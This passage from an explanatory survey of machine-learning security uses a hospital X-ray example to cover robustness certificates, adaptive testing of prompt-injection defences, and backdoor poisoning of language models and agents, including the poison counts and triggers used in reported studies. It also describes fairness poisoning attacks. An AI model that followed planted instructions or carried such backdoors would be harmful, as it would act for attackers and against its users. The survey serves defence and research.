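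Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "pneumonia" and 10 percent "no pneumonia". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

With two labels, the proof is fairly short. Picture the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on the scan. Changing the scan by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud by $r$, and the attack succeeds if less than half of the cloud then lies in the region that the classifier labels "pneumonia". The defender knows only that 90 percent of the original cloud lies in that region, not what shape the region has. The worst possible shape has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, because then the move carries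 copies across it as fast as possible. For 90 percent of the cloud to start on the "pneumonia" side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. After a move of $r$, the share still on that side is

$$\Phi\left(1.28 - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

A move of 0.3 leaves 75 percent there, and a move of 0.64 leaves exactly half. Any other shape leaves at least as much, so "pneumonia" keeps its majority against any move smaller than 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

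A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 steps out of 255 to one pixel, or of 5 steps each to 1,000 pixels. But changing all 50,000 pixels of the X-ray by 4 steps each adds up to a distance of 3.5, far outside the guarantee. A model can therefore have a valid certificate and still fail against the kind of attack used on the ImageNet models in the table.

The defender also has to estimate the shares from a sample. If 900 out of 1,000 copies are classified as "pneumonia", the defender can be 99.9 percent confident only that the true share is at least about 87 percent. That reduces the radius to about 0.56, and the model has to run 1,000 times for each scan.

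More noise widens the radius but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of images at a radius of 0.5, with a model that got 67 percent right when nobody attacked it. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12 and 44 percent. Researchers have since improved these results by using a separate model to remove noise from the copies before classifying them. An alternative is formal verification, in which software checks mathematically whether any change within the limit could alter the answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large networks.

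The first certificate to work on ImageNet used the mathematics of differential privacy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network so that a small change to the pixels can alter the average score of any label by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker can at most divide the top score by $e^\varepsilon$ and multiply the runner-up's by $e^\varepsilon$, so such a change cannot alter the predicted label if the top score is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the runner-up's. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, this holds for any $\varepsilon$ below about 1.1.

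Cohen and colleagues later proved a larger radius without using differential privacy. PixelDP's noise hides the influence of single pixels in the scan given to the model. Despite its name, PixelDP doesn't protect the training data, as DP-SGD does by hiding the influence of single patients on the training.

### Why defences need adaptive attacks

Defences without a proof of robustness have a poor record. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective, though most had done well in their developers' own tests.

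Often, the defence had disrupted the attacker's search without making the model any less vulnerable. Suppose the hospitals round every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classifying a scan. A minute change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. A standard test then finds hardly any adversarial examples, although plenty exist. This is called gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by ignoring that step when computing the gradient, which gives a rough but usable direction.

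Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on hiding gradients. Some used steps like rounding, some randomised the input so that any single gradient was misleading, and others passed the image through so many calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed for each case defeated six completely and the seventh partly. Four of the seven, when tested on their own, had no accuracy left. The method of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47 percent accuracy.

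Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack's search is probably stuck, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attacker failing even when allowed to change the image without limit. Other researchers began to treat passing this checklist as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass and still be hiding its gradients.

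The only convincing test is therefore an adaptive attack. In work that Vassilev and colleagues cite, Tramèr and colleagues designed such attacks for 13 more defences and got around all of them. Even if an adaptive attack fails, that doesn't prove the defence is secure. The failure is stronger evidence when the tester had plenty of time and computing power and wanted to succeed, which developers testing their own defence seldom do.

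### Prompt attacks on language models

Prompt attacks are the counterpart of evasion for language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's restrictions. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read. If the ten hospitals used a language model to summarise referral letters, anyone who could send them a letter could attempt an injection. An attacker can use any wording, so there is no natural equivalent of the pixel limit and no obvious radius to certify.

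Developers have tried adding warnings to the model's instructions, training it on known attacks and placing a filter in front of it. They mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including some where the automated search had failed.

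Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of adversarial examples never worked well but training against new ones did. Some developers now train language models in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained through self-play, whose attacks help make OpenAI's other models more robust.

Models have become much harder to attack since then, but stronger attackers still succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fixed tests stopped being informative in mid-2025, and that attacks from a public contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models less than 1 percent of the time. They then had teams of cooperating AI agents search for prompt injections in 100 invented scenarios. The agents could still reliably make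 models follow planted instructions, and every model's resistance fell sharply as the attacker became more capable. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions, and the Gemini models ran without the outside safeguards that Google can add. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a real attack would do damage, but it suggests that today's low success rates may not last as attackers get better models.

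Results for filters depend heavily on the attack. PIGuard, a classifier built to catch prompt injections, blocked every fixed attack in one set-up of *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for adaptive testing. An adaptive attack that required few resources then succeeded 28 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71 percent with a heavier search and a different test. Filters can also hinder ordinary users. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that its cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless requests.

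A more promising approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to limit what happens next. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only successful defence used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest when the developer knows exactly which strings to block, and harder for information such as a patient's history, which can leak in many different wordings.

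The hospitals could also restrict what the model can do. An assistant that summarises letters but cannot send email can't email records to an attacker, whatever instructions a letter contains. For assistants that need such powers, developers can write rules about which actions are allowed and when. *AutoDojo* found that some defences of this type still protected against adaptive attacks. There is less evidence for these defences than for filters, though, because their developers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of attacks too, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

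## How can training be protected against poisoned data?

Poisoning happens before the model is trained, and how easily a developer can notice it depends on the attacker's goal. Poisoning that lowers accuracy is the easiest to notice. If someone relabels a third of the hospitals' pneumonia scans as healthy, the model will do badly on any trustworthy test set. A backdoor doesn't change the test results, because no test scan carries the trigger. A fairness attack barely changes the overall results. An attacker can also cause a privacy leak by adding records that make other people's records easier to detect in the finished model.

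### How many poisoned documents are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

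The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but on none with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to add a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

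Diluting poisoned data with clean text probably fails because clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of training steps that include poisoned examples.

Anthropic cautions that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful backdoors. The pretraining experiments also did not include the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

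In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed three models through that further training, which used only clean data. The finished models were agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the backdoor made them issue a command the attacker had chosen. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which an agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts. One trigger was a kind of text that appears in users' own requests, and the other was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it.

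| Parameters | Trigger in ordinary requests | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The backdoor remained after the clean training and was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. Standard tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

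However, these results required about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text, which is far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts with the rare string, compared with 20.0 percent for the matching run at the full amount. The lower figure comes from a single training run. The number of documents needed therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and on what training follows, and 250 does not seem to be a general threshold. Neither study found that larger models were safer.

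The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13 percent of text planted in web comments ends up in a training corpus. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is possible with automation.

### Removing outliers

The most obvious defence is to find and delete the poisoned records. In outlier removal, the developer trains a provisional model, compares its internal representations of the records, and drops the records whose representations are farthest from those of others with the same label. For example, if an attacker has labelled pneumonia scans as healthy, the model may represent them very differently from scans of healthy patients.

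Removing unusual data works only if the poison looks unusual. Suppose the hospitals have 100,000 scans, 50 of them poisoned, and drop the most unusual 1 percent. If the poisoned scans all stand out, the hospitals remove them along with 950 genuine ones. If the poisoned scans look typical, the hospitals lose about 1,000 genuine scans and probably keep all or nearly all of the poison. The lost genuine scans tend to come from patients with rare conditions or from small groups, so the defence can make the model worse for minorities. An attacker who knows the method can also choose poison that stays just inside the cut-off.

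Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers must commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. This helps, but the developer still has to find nearly all of the poison. If 250 documents are enough for an attack and the attacker plants 2,500, a filter that catches 90 percent of them leaves 250, so the attack still works.

Poisoned documents can look normal, and the most effective ones in experiments by Hu and colleagues were ordinary prose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that planted text did not seem to affect how quality filters rated a document. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to data from trusted sources. Because no corpus is certain to be clean, they also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can work even if no one knows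 the trigger.

### Voting among separate models

Voting limits the effect of poison without anyone having to find it. It works as follows.

1. The developer assigns every record to one of 50 parts, by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other records.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. For a new scan, each model votes for a label, and the system returns the label with the most votes.

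Changing a record within its part affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading label has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, then $k$ changed records cannot alter the answer as long as

$$k < \frac{n_A - n_B}{2}$$

Suppose the vote is 35 to 15 for "pneumonia". Changing any nine records would at worst make it 26 to 24, so the answer would stay the same. Changing a tenth could make it 25 to 25, and the answer would then depend on how the system breaks ties.

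The hospitals don't need a clean dataset to use this certificate. If their actual models vote 35 to 15 and an attacker has changed at most nine records, models trained on the original data would have given the same answer. The reasoning holds for any scan, including one with a backdoor trigger.

The hospitals can also divide the data to suit the threat they expect. If they put all the scans labelled by one contractor into the same part, that contractor controls only one vote, however many labels they falsify. If the records are split at random, a contractor who mislabels a few hundred scans could affect all 50 models.

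Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and it falls most for rare conditions. If the hospitals have 20 scans of a rare form of pneumonia, at most 20 of the 50 models will have been trained on one, and the other 30 can outvote them.

The other drawback is the amount of computing required. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites a voting system for recognising handwritten digits that used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours to train. These models were tiny, and each took less than half a minute. A voting system of large language models would need a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand 250 changed documents, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models.

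### Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, including a poisoned one. An attacker who changes $k$ records turns the clean dataset into the poisoned one in $k$ steps, and with a budget of $\varepsilon$ each step can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. For any set $S$ of outcomes, leaving out $\delta$ (which also grows with $k$),

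$$P[A(D_{\text{poisoned}}) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P[A(D_{\text{clean}}) \in S]$$

With ten changed records and a budget of 0.1, the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7. With a budget of 2, it is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which provides no protection.

Suppose 5 percent of training runs on the clean data would produce a model that misreads a particular scan. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who changes ten records can raise that to at most 14 percent. With a budget of 2, changing one record could raise it to 37 percent, and for two records the formula gives a limit above 100 percent. These figures assume the budget covers replacing a record. If it covers only adding or removing one, each replacement counts as two steps, and the 14 percent limit rises to 37 percent.

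Unlike voting, this defence needs only one model, trained on all the data. But its guarantee is about the probability of a bad outcome across random training runs, so the model the hospitals release could still be a bad one. A voting certificate guarantees that poisoning within the certified limit can't change the answer for a particular scan.

The main problem is that privacy budgets as small as 0.1 usually reduce accuracy too much. VaultGemma's budget of 2 gives a factor of $e^{500}$ against 250 poisoned sequences, which is too large to guarantee useful protection. The clipping and noise may still weaken real attacks on such a model, but only tests with adaptive attacks could show whether they do.

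### One bound for poisoning, deletion and privacy

Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training certifies a single model without splitting the data. It runs alongside ordinary training and tracks every value that each parameter could have reached if the training data had been different.

1. The developer decides which changes to allow, such as the removal of up to $n$ records or their replacement with anything at all.
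2. The program stores a lowest and a highest possible value for each parameter. At the start of training the two are equal.
3. For each record in a batch, it calculates the lowest and highest gradient that the record could produce, given parameters anywhere within their ranges.
4. It works out the lowest and highest average gradient that the allowed changes could cause, and updates the range of each parameter to match.

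For example, at the first step, a batch of five records might have gradients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for a single parameter, which average 0.3. If one record might be missing, the average lies between 0.25 (without the largest) and 0.35 (without the smallest). Replacement is harder to bound because a malicious record could have an enormous gradient, so the method clips every value, say to between −1 and 1. Replacing one record can then move the average to anywhere from 0 (if the largest becomes −1) to 0.48 (if the smallest becomes 1). This range is almost five times as wide as the one for removal, and it carries over into the next step.

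After training, the program feeds a scan to the model, letting each parameter take any value in its final range. If the lowest possible score for "pneumonia" is above the highest possible score for "no pneumonia", no allowed change to the training data could have altered the answer.

The same check gives different guarantees, depending on which changes the developer allowed. With replacement, it certifies the answer against poisoning. With removal, it shows that the answer would stay the same if up to $n$ patients withdrew their data and the hospitals retrained the model, so the hospitals could keep the system running until they retrain it.

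For privacy, the bound shows how far an answer can depend on one patient. A system can make its answers differentially private by adding noise, but it normally needs enough to cover the case where one record flips the answer. If the bound proves that an answer is stable, less noise gives the same guarantee. The noise protects patients only against people who query the system, because it isn't added to the parameters, which someone might obtain directly.

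In a test on eye scans, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a classifier on batches of 6,000 images. Half of each batch showed a disease the classifier had not seen before, and the researchers assumed that an attacker might have mislabelled some of these images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original classifier until the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch.

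Backdoors were harder to certify because the proof must also cover the trigger in the input, so the model must resist evasion as well. Even with no poisoning, allowing tiny changes to the test images brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50 percent.

The bounds are often much wider than necessary. At each step, the method assumes the worst choice of records separately for every parameter, whereas a real attacker has to pick one set of records for all of them. The excess builds up over training, so the method works best with large batches and few passes over the data. The certificates also assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of records. On handwritten digits, the method took seconds, compared with 20 hours for voting, but voting gave stronger guarantees in every comparison.

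In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact limit of the damage an attacker within set rules could do to a particular training run. They express the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some of its variables are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the attacker changes a particular record. Solving the problem completely gives the most damaging attack the rules allow.

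The time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size, and so far the method has given exact certificates only for small linear models. The 2025 paper reports a test of a similar formulation on a model with ten parameters and 128 training records, where the attacker could flip one label. The exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave parameter ranges whose widths added up to 15.3. The fast method took about two seconds, and its widths added up to 339.7. An X-ray classifier can have millions of parameters, so in the hospitals' case exact certification mainly helps researchers find where the faster bounds are loose.

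### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker can use poisoning to make it easier to detect whether a certain patient's scan is in the training data. The attacker adds copies of the scan with the wrong label, which lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. That confidence will then be noticeably higher if the training data also contains the genuine record. Adding correctly labelled copies wouldn't help, because the model would be confident in the correct label whether or not the hospitals had the original.

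In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) tested whether poisoning makes membership easier to infer, using the LiRA attack on 250 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. For one image, of a ship, models that had trained on it gave the correct label a probability of 99.99 to 100 percent without poisoning, and models that hadn't gave it 99.98 to 100 percent, so the two could not be told apart reliably. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, the ranges were 0.4 to 28.5 percent for models that had trained on the image and 0 to 2.4 percent for those that hadn't, so any probability above 2.4 percent showed that a model had trained on it.

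With eight mislabelled copies per image, the attack identified 59 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, compared with 7 percent without poisoning. Poisoning increased the risk most for the images that had been safest. Among the 5 percent that were hardest to detect, four copies raised the share of members identified from 0.1 to 43 percent. An attacker can therefore target an ordinary scan, which would normally be hard to identify as a member, and make it as exposed as a rare one.

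Poisoning also let the attack work with less computation. With 16 copies, checking whether the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold identified 43 percent of members without any reference models. Poisoning made data extraction easier too. The researchers hid a six-digit number in a language model's training text, and poisoning 64 sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to recover it from 9,018 to 230.

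An attacker who supplies much of the data can expose everyone else's records at once. In another experiment, one of two parties contributed half of the training images and gave them all the same label. The attack then identified 16 percent of the other party's images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, up from 9 percent. Cryptography that lets two hospitals train a model together without seeing each other's scans wouldn't prevent this attack, because a malicious hospital can follow the protocol exactly and still choose its own data dishonestly.

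Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the poison, and a search for identical scans with conflicting labels would catch the simplest version of the attack. An attacker can evade that check by using a similar image instead of an identical one. In their tests, this change reduced the share of members identified by a factor of less than 1.6.

They also tried limiting the loss any one record could contribute to training. A moderate limit removed most of the benefit attackers got from targeted poisoning but did little against ordinary membership inference. A very strict limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to random guessing, but it cut the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 percent, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success.

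Differential privacy is a sounder defence here than it is against backdoors. Its guarantee for a patient's record concerns only the effect of including that record, so it holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains, including any number of records written by an attacker. A given privacy budget therefore sets the same limit on membership inference with or without poisoning.

This weakens the case for larger privacy budgets such as 8, which developers justify by the poor performance of real attacks. That evidence comes mostly from attackers who couldn't alter the training data. Poisoning moves ordinary records closer to the worst case that the formal limit describes, so tests of a model with a large budget should include poisoning.

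### When attackers work together

In *Truth Serum*, one attacker both poisons the data and carries out the inference. In a 2026 study, Duddu and colleagues consider attackers who divide these tasks. For instance, a labelling contractor could poison the hospitals' data and sell the resulting advantage to someone who later queries the model.

They name three factors through which poisoning can help a later attack. It can lengthen the tail of the data by adding unusual records, which the model tends to memorise. It can make the model behave more differently on its training data than on other data, or more differently on one demographic group than on another. Attackers who strike only after training can help each other by sharing knowledge, and for them the study lists four factors:

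- how good the attacker's own data are
- how closely those data match the distribution of the training data
- how closely the attacker's copy of the model behaves like the original
- how similar the copy's architecture is

An analyst can predict whether two attackers would gain by colluding by finding a factor that the earlier attack increases and checking whether the later attack benefits from it. For example, poisoning lengthens the tail of the data's distribution, and membership inference works better on long-tailed data, so poisoning should help it. The method accounts for the published cases, but this is weak evidence because Duddu and colleagues drew the factors from the same literature. Predictions for untested pairs of attacks are a better test, and they tested five. The table shows one result from each. In distribution inference, the attacker works out the make-up of the training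 data, such as the share of men, and in attribute inference, a sensitive trait of one person.

| Earlier attack | Later attack | Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Model theft | Copy agrees with original | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| Model theft | Distribution inference | Correct guesses | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Data extraction | Membership inference | Members identified | 1.5% | 3.5% |
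| Data extraction | Attribute inference | AUC | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Data extraction | Distribution inference | Correct guesses | 63.4% | 87.7% |

All five results went in the predicted direction, including the one case where Duddu and colleagues expected the earlier attack to hinder the later one. The gain for membership inference was small and shrank when the attacker used more of the extracted records, perhaps because errors in those records added up.

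Only one of the five cases involves poisoning, and there it hindered the later attempt to steal the model. That result is hard to interpret because the poisoning also lowered the original model's accuracy from 87 to 78 percent, so the thief was copying a worse model and the hospitals would have noticed a problem. The study also reports the dose inconsistently, as 0.05 to 0.2 percent of the data in the description and 5 to 20 percent in the results. The evidence that poisoning strengthens privacy attacks therefore comes from *Truth Serum* and the other earlier work that the study surveys.

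Whether collusion is worthwhile also depends on what the later attacker already has. If the hospitals publish their model's parameters, an attacker can copy the model without a partner. But an attacker who arrives after training can no longer change the training data, so they can benefit from poisoning only if an earlier attacker did it.

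## Can a model be made unfair on purpose, and what prevents it?

Since 2020, researchers have made many kinds of classifier unfair on purpose by adding or relabelling training records. Most of their experiments use small tables of personal data that include each person's sex or race, and the model predicts something like a bad loan or a new arrest. They have worked much less on defences.

### Early attacks

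Poisoning designed to lower accuracy does fairly little to fairness, so a fairness attacker needs a different goal. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote one down. The attacker takes a set of clean records, labels everyone in the disadvantaged group "favourable" and everyone in the advantaged group "unfavourable", and looks for poison that makes the trained model $f$ disagree with those labels as much as possible:

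$$\max_{\text{poison}} \sum_{x \in \text{disadvantaged}} \ell(f(x), \text{favourable}) + \lambda \sum_{x \in \text{advantaged}} \ell(f(x), \text{unfavourable})$$

The factor $\lambda$ makes up for the groups' different sizes. The attacker then builds the poisoned records one at a time.

1. The attacker copies a training record and flips its label. Without the flip, the model would already classify the record correctly, and the gradient would be close to zero.
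2. The attacker calculates how a small change to the record's features would change the retrained model, and so the sum above.
3. The attacker moves the features a step in the direction that raises the sum, within the range of values seen in the training data, and repeats this until the gain is negligible.

Solans and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on 2,000 invented records and on COMPAS, a dataset about 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to predict rearrest within two years. An attacker who knew the model and its training data could steadily widen the disparity by adding more poisoned records, with a modest loss of accuracy. An attacker with only similar data and a substitute model also succeeded, but the results became erratic once the poisoned share passed about 20 percent, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Poisoned records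 designed for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) added two more methods. One, an influence attack, also uses gradients to push the advantaged group towards the favourable side of the model's decision boundary and the disadvantaged group towards the other side. A weight lets the attacker choose between harming fairness and harming accuracy. The attacker needs the training data and the model's gradients, and the published algorithm also uses the test set, which few real attackers would have.

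The anchoring attack needs no gradients. The attacker picks a rejected member of the advantaged group and places records labelled "favourable" next to that person, then does the reverse for an accepted member of the disadvantaged group. The model learns to apply the labels on these records to similar people.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on COMPAS and on datasets about German credit and drug use, with groups defined by gender. They added 10 to 100 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. The influence attack harmed fairness most. Two teams later tried to reproduce the results. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues, in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not do so from the paper alone, but with the published code and many assumptions they found support for three of its five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a paper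 of the same name, confirmed most of the claims and published a list of errors.

### How group membership takes over

A naive Bayes classifier shows why such attacks work. It treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the odds. For a person in group $s$ with one other feature $x$, the odds of a positive answer are

$$\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} \times \frac{P(S=s \mid Y=1)}{P(S=s \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(X=x \mid Y=1)}{P(X=x \mid Y=0)}$$

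and the model answers "yes" if they are above 1.

Suppose a lender has 100 records. Group 1 has 30 positives and 20 negatives, and group 0 has 20 positives and 30 negatives. Group 1 has 60 percent of all positives and 40 percent of all negatives, so belonging to it favours a positive answer by 1.5 to 1. In both groups, 60 percent of the positives and 30 percent of the negatives have a steady income, so a steady income favours a positive answer by 2 to 1.

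An attacker now adds 50 positives to group 1 and 50 negatives to group 0, and gives half of each set a steady income. Group 1 then has 80 of the 100 positives and 20 of the 100 negatives, so belonging to it is 4:1 evidence for a positive label. The new records also weaken the evidence from income, from 2:1 to about 1.4:1.

| Applicant | Odds before | Answer before | Odds after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
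| Group 1, steady income | 3.0 | yes | 5.5 | yes |
| Group 1, no steady income | 0.86 | no | 3.0 | yes |
| Group 0, steady income | 1.33 | yes | 0.34 | no |
| Group 0, no steady income | 0.38 | no | 0.19 | no |

The attack makes the model's answers, which had depended only on income, depend only on the group. On the 100 genuine records, the equalized odds difference rises from 0 to 1, its maximum, while accuracy falls only from 65 to 60 percent. Ten poisoned records per group would have been enough to change the same answers.

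Chan and Tong proved that with enough poisoned data of this kind, a naive Bayes classifier always ends up predicting from group membership alone.

### The Proportional Fairness Attack

Chan and Tong turned this idea into an attack on any classifier. The attacker trains a substitute model and looks for people whose predictions don't yet match their group, such as members of the advantaged group whom the model rejects. The attacker adds copies of their records with the label that matches their group, retrains the substitute and repeats. After making 100 candidate sets of poisoned records, the attacker keeps the one that best combines disparity with accuracy.

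The attack needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees. The table compares it with the version of the anchoring attack that picks its targets at random and keeps the most unfair result. Both attacks added one poisoned record for every clean one. The nearest-neighbour model gives the most common answer among similar training records.

| Data and model | Anchoring: accuracy (points) | Anchoring: equalized odds difference | Proportional: accuracy (points) | Proportional: equalized odds difference |
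|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | −6.5 | +0.37 | −23.5 | +0.83 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −13.4 | +0.67 | −28.1 | +0.77 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | −1.7 | −0.04 | −30.6 | +0.78 |
| COMPAS, nearest neighbours | −5.5 | +0.05 | −4.4 | +0.16 |

At this dose the attack is mostly not stealthy, although Chan and Tong call it that. Accuracy fell by between 4 and 42 percentage points across all twelve combinations of data and model, and the smallest fall came with the smallest rise in disparity. Smaller doses lowered accuracy less and raised disparity less.

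A very unfair model is hard to hide because one that predicts from the group alone can only be as accurate as group membership is informative about the outcome. In the invented hospital figures used earlier to explain the two disparity measures, the model was right for 90.5 percent of patients. If it flagged every man and no woman, it would be right for 52.5 percent. The lender's attack reduced accuracy so little because income was barely more informative than group membership.

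A careful attacker would target a small group instead. If 5 percent of the hospitals' patients are young women and a fifth of those women have pneumonia, young women with pneumonia make up 1 percent of all patients. A model that missed all of them would lose at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, which the hospitals could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

### What the attacker needs

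These experiments assume a powerful attacker. Chan and Tong's has access to the whole training set and, in the table above, can double its size. If the ten hospitals had 100,000 scans, even a 10 percent share would mean 10,000 poisoned scans. One of the hospitals or a large labelling contractor could manage that, but an outsider probably couldn't.

Some attacks work under weaker assumptions. The substitute-model attack by Solans and colleagues needs only similar data, and the label-flipping attack on chest X-rays by Kulkarni and colleagues needs no access to the images. An attacker who targets one small group also needs less poison, because the effect depends on the poison's share of that group's data.

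*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that exploits demographic bias already present in a finished model, without access to its training data or parameters. Securing the training process can't stop such an attack, but reducing that bias should leave less to exploit.

### Fairness constraints can make poisoning easier

An attacker who controls part of the training data can undermine the obvious defense, which is to train the model under a fairness constraint. The constraint forces the model's error rates to be nearly equal across groups, but only on the training data.

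Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested this with logistic regression on COMPAS, comparing Black and white defendants. They added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. In the version shown here, the attacker could choose which genuine records to add but couldn't change their features or labels. Each result for a model under attack comes from the strongest such attack they tried on it.

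| Gap allowed in training | Gap on test data, no attack | Gap on test data, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The constraints worked well without an attack, but under attack every constrained model treated the groups less equally than the unconstrained one, and the strictest constraint gave the worst result. The constrained models also lost more accuracy. With two poisoned records for every ten clean ones, they did little better than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

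The constraint causes this by giving small groups more weight. Suppose the hospitals have 10,000 scans, 500 of them from women with pneumonia. An attacker adds 500 healthy-looking scans of women, all labelled "pneumonia". An unconstrained model can ignore these, since getting them all wrong lowers its training accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. A constrained model can't, because they make up half of the scans labelled as women with pneumonia. If it classifies them as healthy, it appears to miss at least half of all ill women, and it must then miss a similar share of ill men to satisfy the constraint. Otherwise, it must fit the false labels and flag healthy women as ill.

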